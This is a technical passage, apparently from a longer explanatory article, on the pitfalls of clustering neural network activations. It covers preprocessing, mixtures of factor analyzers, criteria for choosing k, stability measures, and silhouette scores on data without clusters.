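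A coordinate that equals 8,000 for every token has no effect on k-means, since it adds nothing to the distance between two tokens. Coordinates that are huge for only some tokens cause the trouble. Suppose one token in 1,000 has the value 8,000 in one coordinate, all other tokens have values near 0 there, and each of 1,500 further coordinates has variance 1. The first coordinate then accounts for 97.7% of the total variance. K-means with k = 2 will separate the rare tokens from the rest, which leaves almost none of that coordinate's variance within the clusters.

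The rare tokens in this example form a real cluster, compact and far from the rest. But the cluster reflects how the network handles sentence openings and punctuation, so a researcher looking for kinds of meaning would learn little from it. With a larger k, some centroids may still go to these tokens, leaving fewer for the other 99.9%. The simplest remedy is often to remove such tokens before clustering and report the removal.

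### What preprocessing does to the partition

Researchers often transform activations before clustering them. Each transformation changes which points count as close, and so it can change the partition completely. The two long parallel clusters show how much:

| Preprocessing | Variance removed by the true clusters | Variance removed by the crosswise cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 58% |
| Standardising | 45% | 32% |
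| Standardising, with the clusters lying at 45° to the axes | 8% | 58% |
| Whitening, at any angle | 45% | 32% |
| Keeping only the first principal component | 0% | 64% |

**Standardising** subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no single one can dominate. In the example with massive activations, the extreme coordinate's share falls from 97.7% to less than 0.1%. Standardising also lets k-means recover the parallel clusters if they lie along an axis. If they lie diagonally, both coordinates already have the same variance, so dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the data. The directions in which activations vary most may not line up with individual units, so standardising can leave much of the stretching in place. It also enlarges coordinates that contain mostly noise.

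**Scaling activations to unit length** puts them all on a sphere and discards differences in magnitude. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so ordinary k-means on unit vectors groups points by **cosine distance**, which is 1 − cos θ. Spherical k-means also scales the centroids to unit length, which makes every boundary pass through the origin. *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* (2016) derives it as the limit of a mixture, with equal weights and equal concentrations, of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are the spherical counterpart of round Gaussians. Spherical k-means therefore still assumes that clusters of directions are round and equally wide.

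Scaling activations to unit length limits the influence of a massive activation, since no two points on the unit sphere are more than 2 apart. But angles, unlike straight-line distances, depend on where the origin is. The points (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998. Subtracting their mean gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. If all activations share a large offset, clustering by cosine can give unrelated results before and after centring.

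**Whitening** rotates the data to their principal components and then divides each component by its standard deviation. The data then have variance 1 in every direction, so k-means no longer favors cuts across the direction with the most variance. Instead, it cuts across the direction where a cut removes the largest share of the variance. This helps when the clusters are equal in size, because a cut between two well-separated peaks removes more than the 64% of variance that the best cut removes from a Gaussian. But whitening can hurt when the sizes are very unequal. In the example with 990 and 10 points, the best cut along the line removes only 47%, so if the data also vary in other, Gaussian directions, k-means will cut across one of those and fail to separate the small cluster.

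In a layer with thousands of units, whitening also scales up thousands of low-variance directions, many of them mostly noise, until they count as much as the first component. Whitening requires reliable variance estimates in every direction, which a few hundred activations cannot provide. Raykov and colleagues point out that a single linear transformation can make all the clusters round only if they share a covariance matrix, and that finding the transformation is probably as hard as finding the clusters.

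**Principal component reduction** keeps the directions of greatest variance and drops the others. It helps when the differences between clusters cause most of the variance in the directions it keeps. In the earlier example with two kinds of input that differ by 0.1 in each of 2,880 units, the direction between the means has variance 8.2 and every other direction has variance 1, so one component keeps the whole difference. In the example of parallel clusters, the first component runs along their length, and keeping only that one removes the gap between them. Massive activations make the reduction riskier, because a rule such as "keep 90% of the variance" may leave only one or two components, which mainly describe a few punctuation marks and opening tokens.

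Transforming the activations does not test whether they form clusters. Trying every transformation and keeping the partition that is easiest to interpret makes a continuum more likely to look like distinct clusters.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Another option is to keep the mixture and drop the round components. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this for the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a mixture of factor analyzers. In this model, an activation from component k has the form

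x = μₖ + Λₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the component's centre, z is a list of R independent standard normal numbers, and Λₖ is a matrix whose R columns are the directions in which the component stretches. The noise ε is independent in each coordinate, with variances on the diagonal of a matrix Ψ that all components share. The density of the whole is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, ΛₖΛₖᵀ + Ψ),

where N(x; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance Σ. Setting every Λₖ to zero, Ψ to σ² in every coordinate and all weights equal gives back the mixture behind k-means. With the Λₖ free, each component can be long in its own directions, and the boundaries between components can curve.

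Shafran and colleagues set R = 10. For a layer with 4,096 units, this takes about 41,000 numbers per component, compared with 8.4 million for an unrestricted covariance matrix. They trained mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components on two layers of each model, using 100 million activations for each mixture. They ran k-means on a random sample of 4 million activations to get the starting centres, then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions, noise and weights to make the data more probable. Starting from random activations or from pure noise gave a worse fit than starting from k-means, so the components found depend partly on the starting point.

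Some of the resulting components are narrow and cover a single token or pattern, such as the word "National" in different contexts, while others cover a broad theme, such as film genres. Shafran and colleagues had a language model label a sample of components as narrow or broad, and its labels matched those of human annotators on a test set. The share of narrow components in Gemma rose markedly as the number of components grew, but most of Llama's were still broad at 32,000 components. Shafran and colleagues suggest that Gemma's activations group mainly by token and Llama's more by meaning, and that differences in the two architectures may be part of the reason.

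### Components that tile a continuum

A mixture model can fit data well even when its components are not separate clusters. Points spread evenly along a line have no clusters, but ten narrow Gaussians placed side by side fit them much better than one, and a hundred fit them better still. The larger mixture would also fit held-out data better, because it is closer to the true density. Similarly, flat ten-dimensional patches can cover a curved surface that has no clusters.

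Shafran and colleagues report that neighbouring components often "tile" a broader concept. For example, separate components for happiness and surprise lie in a neighbourhood about emotions. They compared each of 670 components from the mixtures of 8,000 with its three nearest neighbours. For 61%, at least one neighbour had the same theme, and for 20% all three did. We would expect this if the mixture had cut a continuum into pieces, but distinct clusters with related meanings would also produce it.

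They also found that k-means with the same number of groups had 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's mean squared error when reconstructing activations. That is evidence against round groups, but the mixture also uses ten more numbers to describe each point's position within its component, which would reduce the error on a stretched continuum too.

Another argument for the components is that they can steer a model. Steering means changing an activation while the model runs to change its output, here by moving the activation part of the way towards a component's centre. Shafran and colleagues compared this with steering by sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as sums of directions from a large learned dictionary. The mixture's median score was roughly double that of the autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, but it did worse at one of the Llama layers. These results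 show that a location in activation space affects what the model writes, but not that the location has empty space around it. Moving an activation towards the average angry review could make the text angrier even if reviews ran smoothly from angry to delighted.

Appapogu and colleagues tested steering with six concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week. On Gemma-3-1B, the mixture scored 1.40 out of 2, points drawn from a round cloud around the concept's average activation scored 1.39, and a single factor analyzer scored 1.58. The comparison is not quite even, because the mixture was fitted to general text, while the other two methods used examples of the concept. The round cloud also did much worse on the other models. Still, on Gemma-3-1B, a method that doesn't divide activations into components steered at least as well as the mixture.

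The best evidence that many components capture something a single one misses comes from Shafran and colleagues, who replaced the mixture with one factor analyzer of the same rank. On a task about facts such as an entity's continent or language, the single analyzer did as well as the mixture. On a task about multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 35.0% on Gemma and 34.8% on Llama, compared with 80.2% and 70.5% for the mixture. One Gaussian is clearly too simple for those activations, but it would also be too simple for a curved continuum, so the result does not settle whether there are gaps in the activations.

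Shafran and colleagues mostly make a weaker claim, that the components are useful units for describing and controlling a model, and their experiments support it. They also write, citing earlier work, that activations "cluster semantically", which is a claim about the data themselves. This is perhaps most plausible for the narrow components, since a vocabulary is a list of distinct tokens and nothing lies halfway between "National" and "in". For film genres or emotions, the claim would need evidence that the density of activations falls between neighbouring components.

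## Choosing the number of groups

The lowest achievable W never rises as k grows, so researchers cannot choose k by minimizing W and rely on other rules instead. Most of these rules compare only partitions into two or more groups, so they yield at least two groups even when the data have no clusters.

### The elbow rule

The elbow rule is to plot W against k and look for a bend. W should fall steeply while each new group separates real clusters, and slowly once new groups only split those clusters. The table gives the share of total variance that remains within groups for three large one-dimensional samples. The three clusters are equally large Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 10 apart.

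| Data | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clusters | 100% | 26.1% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Uniform | 100% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| One Gaussian | 100% | 36.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% | 8.0% |

The three clusters produce a clear bend at k = 3. But the other two curves also bend, most sharply at k = 2, and look like convincing elbows on a chart. In *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) plotted W for several toy datasets and found that the curves looked similar for separated clusters, uniform points and a single normal distribution.

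The sharpness of a bend also depends on how the chart's axes are scaled, since one counts groups and the other measures squared distance. Robert Thorndike, whose 1953 paper usually gets the credit for the elbow rule, raised this problem of units.

### The Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin indices

The Calinski–Harabasz index compares the variance between groups with the variance within them and adjusts both for the number of groups:

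CH(k) = [(T − W)/(k − 1)] / [W/(n − k)].

The user picks the k with the highest Calinski-Harabasz index. The index has the same formula as the F-statistic, which statisticians use to test whether groups have different means. Schubert warns against using the index as a test here, because k-means has already chosen the groups in a way that pushes their means apart.

For points spread uniformly along a line, W is T/k², and the index simplifies to (k + 1)(n − k). With 1,000 points, the index is 2,994 for two groups, 10,890 for ten and 20,580 for twenty. Because it keeps rising over this range, a researcher who picks the highest score will choose the largest number of groups they tried, whether that is ten or twenty.

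In a ten-dimensional cube, by contrast, the index is higher for two groups than for four. Halving one side removes 7.5% of the variance, and halving two sides, which makes four groups, removes 15%, so the index falls from about 0.081n to about 0.059n. Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, drew 50 datasets of 200 points from such a cube, and the index was highest for two groups every time. The number of groups it favours in unclustered data therefore depends on the dimension and on the range of k tested.

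The Davies–Bouldin index is

DB(k) = (1/k) Σᵢ max_{j≠i} (Sᵢ + Sⱼ)/Mᵢⱼ,

where Sᵢ is the typical distance from the points of group i to their centroid and Mᵢⱼ is the distance between two centroids. Lower values are better, since they mean compact groups that lie far apart. If S is the root-mean-square distance, equal slices of a uniform line score 0.58 for every k. By contrast, the two kinds of input whose means differ by 0.1 in each of 2,880 units score 20, although the density has two peaks 5.4 standard deviations apart. Small scatter in thousands of directions adds up to a large S. For activations, a poor score may reflect only the number of dimensions.

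### Five criteria and five answers

In *The elbow statistic*, Pérez-Reche (2026) drew 200 points from three round Gaussians in the plane, two of which overlap. He grouped them by Ward's method, which starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises W the least. The Calinski–Harabasz index gave nine groups, and the Davies–Bouldin index gave six. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups, gave two. Two rules based on the gap statistic, which compares W with its value on uniform data, gave one and four.

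Two groups is a defensible answer if the overlapping components share a density peak, but nine is hard to defend under any definition of a cluster. The six may not be a fair result for the Davies–Bouldin index, because Pérez-Reche took the index's maximum, although by its formula smaller values are better.

Criteria for choosing k also disagree on the outputs of a real network. In *CytoNet*, Schiffer, Boztoprak and colleagues (2025) trained a network on microscope images of human brain tissue and clustered its features within two regions, each of which anatomists divide into two areas. When they set k = 2, k-means recovered the anatomists' areas better from these features than from two alternative descriptions of the tissue. They then tried to choose k from the data using the silhouette score, Calinski–Harabasz, Davies–Bouldin, the gap statistic and a stability measure. The five criteria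 did not give one consistent value across regions and brains. Schiffer and colleagues think graded or hierarchical organisation makes k especially hard to choose.

### The elbow statistic

Pérez-Reche turns the bend in the curve into a number:

δₖ = (Wₖ₋₁ − Wₖ)/(Wₖ − Wₖ₊₁) − 1.

This divides the drop in W from k − 1 to k groups by the drop from k to k + 1. Rescaling the whole dataset multiplies both drops by the same factor, so the result doesn't depend on the units. Schubert's survey of elbow detectors includes the same formula, from a 2017 paper on curvature. For the three clusters in the table, δ₃ is about 77 and δ₄ is 0. For the uniform line, the largest value is δ₂, at 4.4.

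A bend of 4.4 on data without clusters shows why the statistic needs a baseline. For points spread evenly in D dimensions, W falls in proportion to k^(−2/D) when k is large. The ratio of the curve's second derivative to its slope, with the sign reversed, is then

δₖ ≈ (1 + 2/D)/k.

On a line, the formula gives 0.30 for k = 10, close to the true value of 0.35, but 1.5 for k = 2, where the true value is 4.4. It is of little use for a layer with thousands of dimensions, because k would have to be astronomically large. Pérez-Reche shows separately that for k-means on round data, with n and k held fixed, the expected value approaches zero as the dimension grows.

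His test, ElbowSig, estimates the baseline by simulation instead:

1. Cluster the real data for every k up to some maximum and compute each δₖ.
2. Draw, say, 200 datasets of the same size from a uniform distribution over a box around the data, and treat them the same way. The sides of the box can follow the original coordinates or the principal components.
3. For each k, take as the p-value the share of uniform datasets with a δₖ at least as large as the real one.
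4. Compare the p-values with a threshold, either for each k on its own or with a correction for having tried many values.

In the example with 200 points and a box aligned with the original coordinates, k = 2 and k = 3 both passed the uncorrected threshold. With a box aligned with the principal components, only k = 3 did. After the correction, no value of k passed with either box.

Pérez-Reche also simulated 100 datasets of 200 points for each of four settings, with the centres placed at random in a cube of side 20. He again used Ward's method. The table gives the number of datasets in which each procedure selected the true number of components. Here the test uses the uncorrected threshold, and the gap statistic uses its original selection rule.

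| Components | ElbowSig | Gap statistic | Calinski–Harabasz | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 2 dimensions, standard deviation 1 | 82 | 81 | 70 | 64 |
| 3 in 5 dimensions, standard deviation 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| 3 in 5 dimensions, standard deviation 4 | 77 | 69 | 50 | 43 |
| 5 in 20 dimensions, standard deviation 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

ElbowSig looks best in a comparison that favours it, since it can flag several values of k per dataset while the other procedures choose only one. In the first setting, it flagged 134 values in 100 datasets. In the third setting, choosing the k with the largest gap found the correct k 81 times, more often than ElbowSig did.

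Some of the extra values of k are errors if the aim is to find clusters. Pérez-Reche ran k-means on datasets with three components, each a single Gaussian, in five dimensions, using a uniform reference box aligned with the principal components. The test flagged k = 3 in 99 datasets and k = 6 in 22. He interprets such results as variation within clusters that differs from the uniform reference. That is fair, but a Gaussian differs from a uniform box without containing any clusters.

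The number of groups found in real data also depends on the clustering method. In data on 700 people described by 258 genetic markers, tested with the same kind of box and the correction, 4 and 9 groups were significant with k-means. With a Gaussian mixture, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 were significant, and with Ward's method, no number was.

### Criteria that cannot return one group

Calinski–Harabasz divides by k − 1, Davies–Bouldin requires a second centroid, and the silhouette score requires a nearest other group, so none of them is defined at k = 1. Changing a formula to give it a value there doesn't necessarily help. Tibshirani and Walther note that if Calinski–Harabasz divided by k instead, its value at k = 1 would be zero, and any partition with a positive value would still score higher. The elbow statistic is also undefined at k = 1, but ElbowSig can at least return the result that no k is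 significant.

The largest k tried can also determine the number of groups chosen. Schubert applied the curvature formula, which is the elbow statistic without a test, to data from a single normal distribution. It gave 3 groups when k could go up to 10 and 21 when k could go up to 25. The Davies–Bouldin index gave 10 and 22 for the same ranges. If a study tries k from 2 to 10 and reports that 10 was best, the result may depend more on that range than on the layer.

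Some criteria do allow k = 1, including the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a mixture model for fitting the data and penalises each parameter. *Evaluation of the number of clusters in a data set using p-values* (Modak, 2026) tested BIC on 100 samples from a single five-dimensional Gaussian with correlated coordinates. BIC selected one component for all 100 samples when components could be ellipsoidal, but for none when they had to be round. A layer's activations usually vary more in some directions than in others, so BIC with round components would probably report several clusters for an unclustered layer.

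Modak proposes a test that starts with two groups and adds more only while the evidence supports them. For each point, it tests whether the distances to points in its own group and to points in the nearest other group have the same distribution, then averages the p-values. With a threshold of 0.01, it returned one group for at least 99 of the 100 Gaussian samples. The individual p-values are hard to justify because k-means makes distances within a group short whether or not there are clusters, so the support for the method comes from its simulations.

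### Prediction strength

Another approach is to ask whether the same groups come back in new data. Tibshirani and Walther measure this with prediction strength:

1. Split the data at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Run k-means with the same k on each half.
3. Assign every test point to the nearest training centroid.
4. For each test group, find the proportion of its pairs of points that the training centroids also put together.
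5. Take the lowest proportion among the test groups, and average it over several random splits.

If A₁, …, Aₖ are the test groups and nⱼ is the number of points in Aⱼ, the prediction strength for one split is

ps(k) = minⱼ [1/(nⱼ(nⱼ − 1))] Σ_{i≠i′ in Aⱼ} D(i, i′),

where D(i, i′) is 1 if the training centroids put points i and i′ in the same group and 0 otherwise. Suppose a test group has 100 points and the training centroids put 90 of them in one group and 10 in another. The proportion is then (90 × 89 + 10 × 9)/(100 × 99), or 0.82. Working with pairs avoids having to decide which training group corresponds to which test group.

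With one group every pair stays together, so the prediction strength ps(1) is 1. Tibshirani and Walther choose the largest k whose prediction strength is above a threshold of 0.8 to 0.9. The procedure can therefore return k = 1, and it did so for all 50 of their uniform datasets in ten dimensions. It also found the right number of clusters in all 50 datasets that had three clusters of only 33 points each in 1,000 dimensions.

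They support the threshold with a theorem about clusters that are uniform balls in two or more dimensions, with radius 1 and centres at least 4 apart. As the sample grows, the prediction strength approaches 1 at the true k and is at most 2/3 for any larger k. A larger k forces k-means to cut at least one ball in two. A ball has no longest direction, so k-means cuts it at unrelated angles in the two halves of the data, and many pairs of points that one clustering puts together are separated by the other.

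The argument depends on the clusters being round. In one of their simulations, with two long clusters close together, prediction strength gave two groups in only 7 of 50 datasets and four groups in 31.

### What stability measures

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál explain such failures in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. They call an algorithm stable if its partitions of two independent samples become identical as the samples grow. They consider algorithms that always find the minimum of their objective, which for k-means is W. Whether or not the data contain k clusters, k-means is then stable if a single partition minimises W for the whole distribution, and unstable if several partitions tie because the distribution is symmetric. Rakhlin and Caponnetto likewise prove in *Stability of K-Means Clustering* that a unique minimum makes the solution stable even if a new sample replaces all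 the data.

Points spread uniformly on a line have exactly one best partition for each k: k equal segments. K-means is therefore stable on them for every k. With enough data, prediction strength would pass any threshold below 1 at any given k, so the "largest reliable k" would keep growing with the sample size.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that a slight difference in how many points each cluster holds can make k-means stable with the wrong k. Suppose half the points are uniform between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. With k = 3, k-means must cut one of the two clusters, and both choices are equally good, so it is unstable. If one cluster holds slightly more than half the points, cutting that one is always better. K-means with k = 3 is then stable, although there are still two clusters.

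### A long cloud cut in two

A single Gaussian cloud in the plane, with standard deviation 3 along its length and 1 across, has one component and one density peak. The best k-means partition into two groups cuts it across the middle, where the points are densest.

Across samples of n points, the position of this cut along the cloud's length varies with a standard deviation of about 1.66/√n times the cloud's standard deviation in that direction. For n = 1,000, the cut's standard deviation is 0.16, in a cloud about 12 long. The angle of the cut also varies, but this adds almost nothing. If we split 2,000 points into two halves and cluster each half, the two cuts are about 0.18 apart on average, and only 2.4% of all points fall between them.

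Those points all belong to the same test group and make up 4.7% of it. The proportion of pairs that stay together is about 0.91 in that group and 1 in the other. The prediction strength is therefore 0.91, which passes even the stricter threshold of 0.9. With 25,000 points, the size of the maze study's sample, it would be about 0.97.

A round Gaussian in the plane would score about 0.67. Neither cloud has clusters, and the only difference between them is that one has a longest direction. Activations nearly always have one, so we should expect a stable partition of a layer into two groups even when there are no clusters.

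*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) tries to fix this by also looking at stability within each group. If a group can be split in a stable way, that counts against the partition. The long cloud should fail at k = 2, since each half is still longer than it is wide. But at a larger k, k-means could cut the cloud into pieces about as long as they are wide. These pieces may have no stable split, so the partition could pass.

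### Stability as a necessary check

von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defends a limited use of stability, even though she helped to prove the results against it. She argues that they concern an idealised k-means that always finds the lowest W. Real k-means starts at random and can stop at different local optima. Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, studied this case for well-separated clusters. For two such Gaussians on a line and a suitable choice of starting centroids, k-means with k = 2 nearly always finds both. With k = 3 it splits the first Gaussian about half the time and the second the other half, and this instability shows that k is too large.

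The defence assumes that separated, roughly round clusters exist, but whether a layer's activations contain such clusters is the question being tested. Von Luxburg adds that the defence applies to about ten clusters rather than a hundred. Running k-means many times and keeping the result with the lowest W, as is common, also brings real k-means closer to the idealised version and so weakens the signal.

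Her more modest claim, that nobody should use a completely unstable partition, holds whether or not the data have clusters. If a second sample of text produces quite different groups, the first groups cannot describe the layer. For example, an earlier study had reported at least four classes in the gene activity of 85 breast cancer patients. Tibshirani and Walther applied hierarchical clustering to these data and found a prediction strength of 0.53 for two groups and 0.34 for four. An unstable partition does not show that the data lack clusters, because the sample may be too small, the search may be poor or k may be wrong. If the data form four equal clusters at the corners of a square, the partition at k = 2 is unstable because a horizontal and a vertical cut are equally good.

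Passing the stability check is stronger evidence of clusters if unclustered data would fail it. Von Luxburg describes procedures that compare the stability of the real data with that of null data, often made by shuffling the values of each coordinate separately. This comparison can be misleading because shuffling removes the correlations between coordinates. If the long cloud lies at 45° to the axes, shuffling makes it round, and the long cloud's score of 0.91 looks high compared with the round cloud's 0.67. A Gaussian with the same covariance as the long cloud would also score 0.91, so comparing against it would give no evidence of clusters.

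## Silhouette scores on data without clusters

Prediction strength measures whether a partition reappears in new data. The silhouette score measures whether the groups are compact and far apart, and researchers often cite a high score as evidence of clusters. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, defined it first for a single point i:

- a(i) is the average distance from i to the other points in its own group.
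- b(i) is the average distance from i to the points of the nearest other group, meaning the one with the smallest such average.

The silhouette of the point is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}.

The silhouette value s(i) of a point is close to 1 when the point is much nearer to its own group than to any other, 0 when it is equally near to its own group and the nearest other group, and negative when another group is nearer. A point alone in its group gets 0 by convention. The silhouette score of a partition is the average of s(i) over all points.

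Six evenly spaced points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have an average silhouette of 0.51 when split into {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. For the point at 0, the mean distance to the other points in its group is a = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, and the mean distance to the other group is b = (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4, so its silhouette is (4 − 1.5)/4 = 0.625. The points at 1 and 2 have silhouettes of 0.667 and 0.25, and the right-hand group has the same three values by symmetry.

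The usual bands for interpreting the score come from Leonard Kaufman and Peter Rousseeuw's 1990 textbook *Finding Groups in Data*. *Personalized Web-Based Cognitive Rehabilitation Treatments for Patients with Traumatic Brain Injury* lists 0.71 to 1.0 as strong structure, 0.51 to 0.70 as reasonable, 0.26 to 0.50 as weak and possibly artificial, and anything lower as no substantial structure. According to *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020), many researchers take a score above 0.5 as evidence of clustering and one above 0.7 as strong evidence. Six evenly spaced points score high enough to count as reasonable structure under the first scheme and as evidence of clustering under the second.

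### Scores on a line

The six points are not a fluke of small numbers. Spread points uniformly between 0 and 1 and cut the line at 1/2, as k-means does. For a point x in the left half,

a(x) = x² + (1/2 − x)² and b(x) = 3/4 − x.

The silhouette 1 − a/b is 0.67 at the left end of the group, 0.75 in the middle and 0 at the cut. The average silhouette over the group is 2 − (5/4) ln 3, or about 0.63.

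With more groups, the two end segments still average 0.63. Points in the inner segments have a neighbouring group on both sides and average 9/4 − (5/2) ln 2, or about 0.517. The overall score is therefore 0.59 for three groups and 0.54 for ten. It stays above 0.517 however many groups there are, so a uniform line is in the "reasonable structure" band for every k.

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1, cut at its mean, a point at distance t from the cut has

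a(t) = t(4Φ(t) − 3) + 4φ(t) − 2φ(0) and b(t) = t + √(2/π),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(t) is the probability of a value below t. Averaging 1 − a/b numerically gives 0.55. For comparison, two Gaussians with means three standard deviations apart, which do have two density peaks, score 0.64. That is barely more than the uniform line.

Even an arbitrary cut through points on a line gets a good silhouette score, because points near the ends are always far from the other group. Rousseeuw expected the score to be very low when a clustering method finds no natural grouping. His example was a set of equidistant points, where every silhouette is zero. But n such points need n − 1 dimensions, so no more than two fit on a line.

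He also warned against taking a high score at face value. If seven points coincide and an eighth lies far away, the score for two groups is 0.88. Massive activations have the same effect. In the earlier example, where one token in 1,000 has the value 8,000 in one coordinate, separating those tokens from the rest gives a score of about 0.99, regardless of how the other tokens are arranged.

### The effect of dimension

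In many dimensions the score on unclustered data falls towards zero. Take a round Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d dimensions and cut it through the middle. The centroids lie at distance m = √(2/π) on either side of the cut. For a point at distance t from the cut, the average squared distance to the other group exceeds the average squared distance to its own by

(t + m)² − (t − m)² = 4tm.

The squared distance between two random points is about 2d, so both a and b are close to √(2d). A difference of 4tm between the squares then means a difference of about 4tm/(2√(2d)) between the distances themselves. Dividing by b gives s ≈ tm/d, and since the average of t is m, the average silhouette is

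m²/d = 2/(πd).

This equals the share of variance that the cut removes, which is 0.0064 for 100 dimensions and 0.0002 for 2,880. The distances become nearly equal, as in Rousseeuw's example.

The same dilution affects real clusters. All scores in the following table are for two groups and a large sample. "First component only" means that the score uses only the first principal component.

| Data | Density peaks | Silhouette score |
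|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians on a line, means 3 standard deviations apart | Two | 0.64 |
| Uniform on a line | None | 0.63 |
| One Gaussian on a line | One | 0.55 |
| One Gaussian in many dimensions, first component holding 20% of the variance | One | 0.11 |
| The same, first component only | One | 0.55 |
| Two Gaussians in 2,880 dimensions, means 5.4 standard deviations apart | Two | 0.0025 |
| The same, first component only | Two | 0.78 |

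A low score in a wide layer is therefore not evidence against clusters. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.204, which is below all the bands but could come from either clusters or a continuum. Discarding dimensions can also raise the score of a single Gaussian, which has no clusters, from 0.11 to 0.55.

Tchetchenian, Zekelman and colleagues (2024), in *Deep multimodal saliency parcellation of cerebellar pathways*, used silhouette scores to choose how to represent their data. They trained a network to predict people's strength, endurance, reading and vocabulary from brain scans. They then computed saliencies, which measure how much each input feature affects a prediction, and clustered 53 bundles of nerve fibres by their saliencies. They tried six representations of the bundles, with between 2 and 80 dimensions, and found that fewer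 dimensions gave higher silhouette scores. They chose the three-dimensional representation because it passed the threshold of 0.5 and had a higher median score than the two-dimensional one.

The two-number description gives a bundle's average saliency for the motor tasks and for the cognitive tasks. The third number, (motor − cognitive)/√2, is computed from those two, so adding it only stretches the plane by a factor of √2 along the direction in which motor and cognitive saliency differ. This stretching alone raised the median k-means score from 0.46 to 0.50. The best score was 0.60, for four groups, but points spread uniformly along a line score 0.57 when cut into four. The score is therefore not evidence that the bundles come in four kinds. Four groups may still serve the purpose of Tchetchenian and colleagues, who wanted a useful division of the cerebellar pathways and note that there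 may be no single best number of parts.

The silhouette score also depends on the distance measure. In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) simulated 2,000 points from a single Gaussian with six correlated variables. K-means with two groups scored 0.26 with Euclidean distance, while spherical k-means scored 0.46 with cosine distance. Most of this increase probably comes from squaring, because cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between points scaled to unit length. Squaring makes distances within a group smaller relative to distances between groups, so a score of s becomes roughly 1 − (1 − s)², which turns 0.26 into 0.45.

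Pinto and colleagues saw the same jump in real data, the answers of 8,360 students to six questionnaires, mostly about anxiety. The silhouette score for two groups was 0.31 (weak) with ordinary distances and 0.51 (reasonable) with cosine distances. Both methods mainly separated students with low scores on everything from students with high scores on everything. Pinto and colleagues interpret this as dividing a continuum, which is plausible. But their simulated Gaussian did not have the survey's covariance, so it cannot show what the silhouette score would be for a continuum of that shape.

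Comparing scores between layers or models has the same problem. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, recorded the activations of two Llama models as they reasoned. On coding problems, the silhouette score was 0.13 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.42 for the 70-billion-parameter one, and Anderson concluded that the larger model organises programming into well-separated "strategic modes". But 0.42 is in the weak band, and a single stretched Gaussian can score anywhere from 0 to 0.55, depending on how much of its variance lies along the first component. That share can change with a model's size. For legal reasoning, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. The higher score on coding problems could therefore come from clusters or from a more stretched cloud.

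### Taking the best score over several k

Researchers usually compute the silhouette score for a range of k and report the highest. An example in the R documentation for *pam.object* does this for every k from 2 to 20. Kaufman and Rousseeuw use the name "silhouette coefficient" only for this maximum.

The highest silhouette score across several values of k is on average higher than the score for a k fixed in advance. If the scores for k = 2 to 10 were independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ, the highest of the nine would average 1.49σ above that mean. Scores from one dataset are correlated, which makes this difference smaller. But researchers often vary other choices as well as k. Tchetchenian and colleagues compared six representations, two clustering algorithms and k from 2 to 14. Together, these choices give 156 scores for the same 53 bundles.

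The expected score also changes with k, so the k with the highest score can reflect the overall shape of the data. For points spread uniformly along a line, the score is highest at k = 2. In simulations by Pinto and colleagues, fully random data in six dimensions scored between 0.12 and 0.135, with the highest score at k = 10, the largest value they tried. A round Gaussian scored highest at k = 7, with 0.115. Data with five real clusters scored 0.82 at k = 5, far above every unclustered dataset in the study.

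Hennig and Lin point out that the advice to maximise the score over k is not based on any analysis of how the score should change as k grows. They instead calibrate the score for each k by subtracting the mean score of artificial datasets drawn from a null model and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores, then choose the k with the largest result. To test whether there are clusters at all, someone who reports the best of nine scores should also compare it with the best of nine from each artificial dataset.

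The baseline silhouette score can be far from zero. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) reports a score of 0.062 for a clustering of 619 knotted-cord records by 27 features. The same procedure gave an average score of 0.259 on datasets in which each feature had been shuffled separately. Choosing a null model is a separate problem, and shuffling is often a poor choice.

### The polysemanticity index

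Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, built such a calibration into a score for single units. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts. They studied ResNet-50, a network that classifies images, and computed the geometric part of their index in five steps:

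1. Find the 50 image patches that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Convert each patch into 512 numbers with CLIP, a separate network trained on images and text.
3. Run k-means with cosine distance for k = 2 to 5 and keep the highest silhouette score, S.
4. Apply 20 random rotations to the 50 points, score each rotated set, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores.
5. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, Ŝ = 1/(1 + exp(−(S − μ)/σ)).

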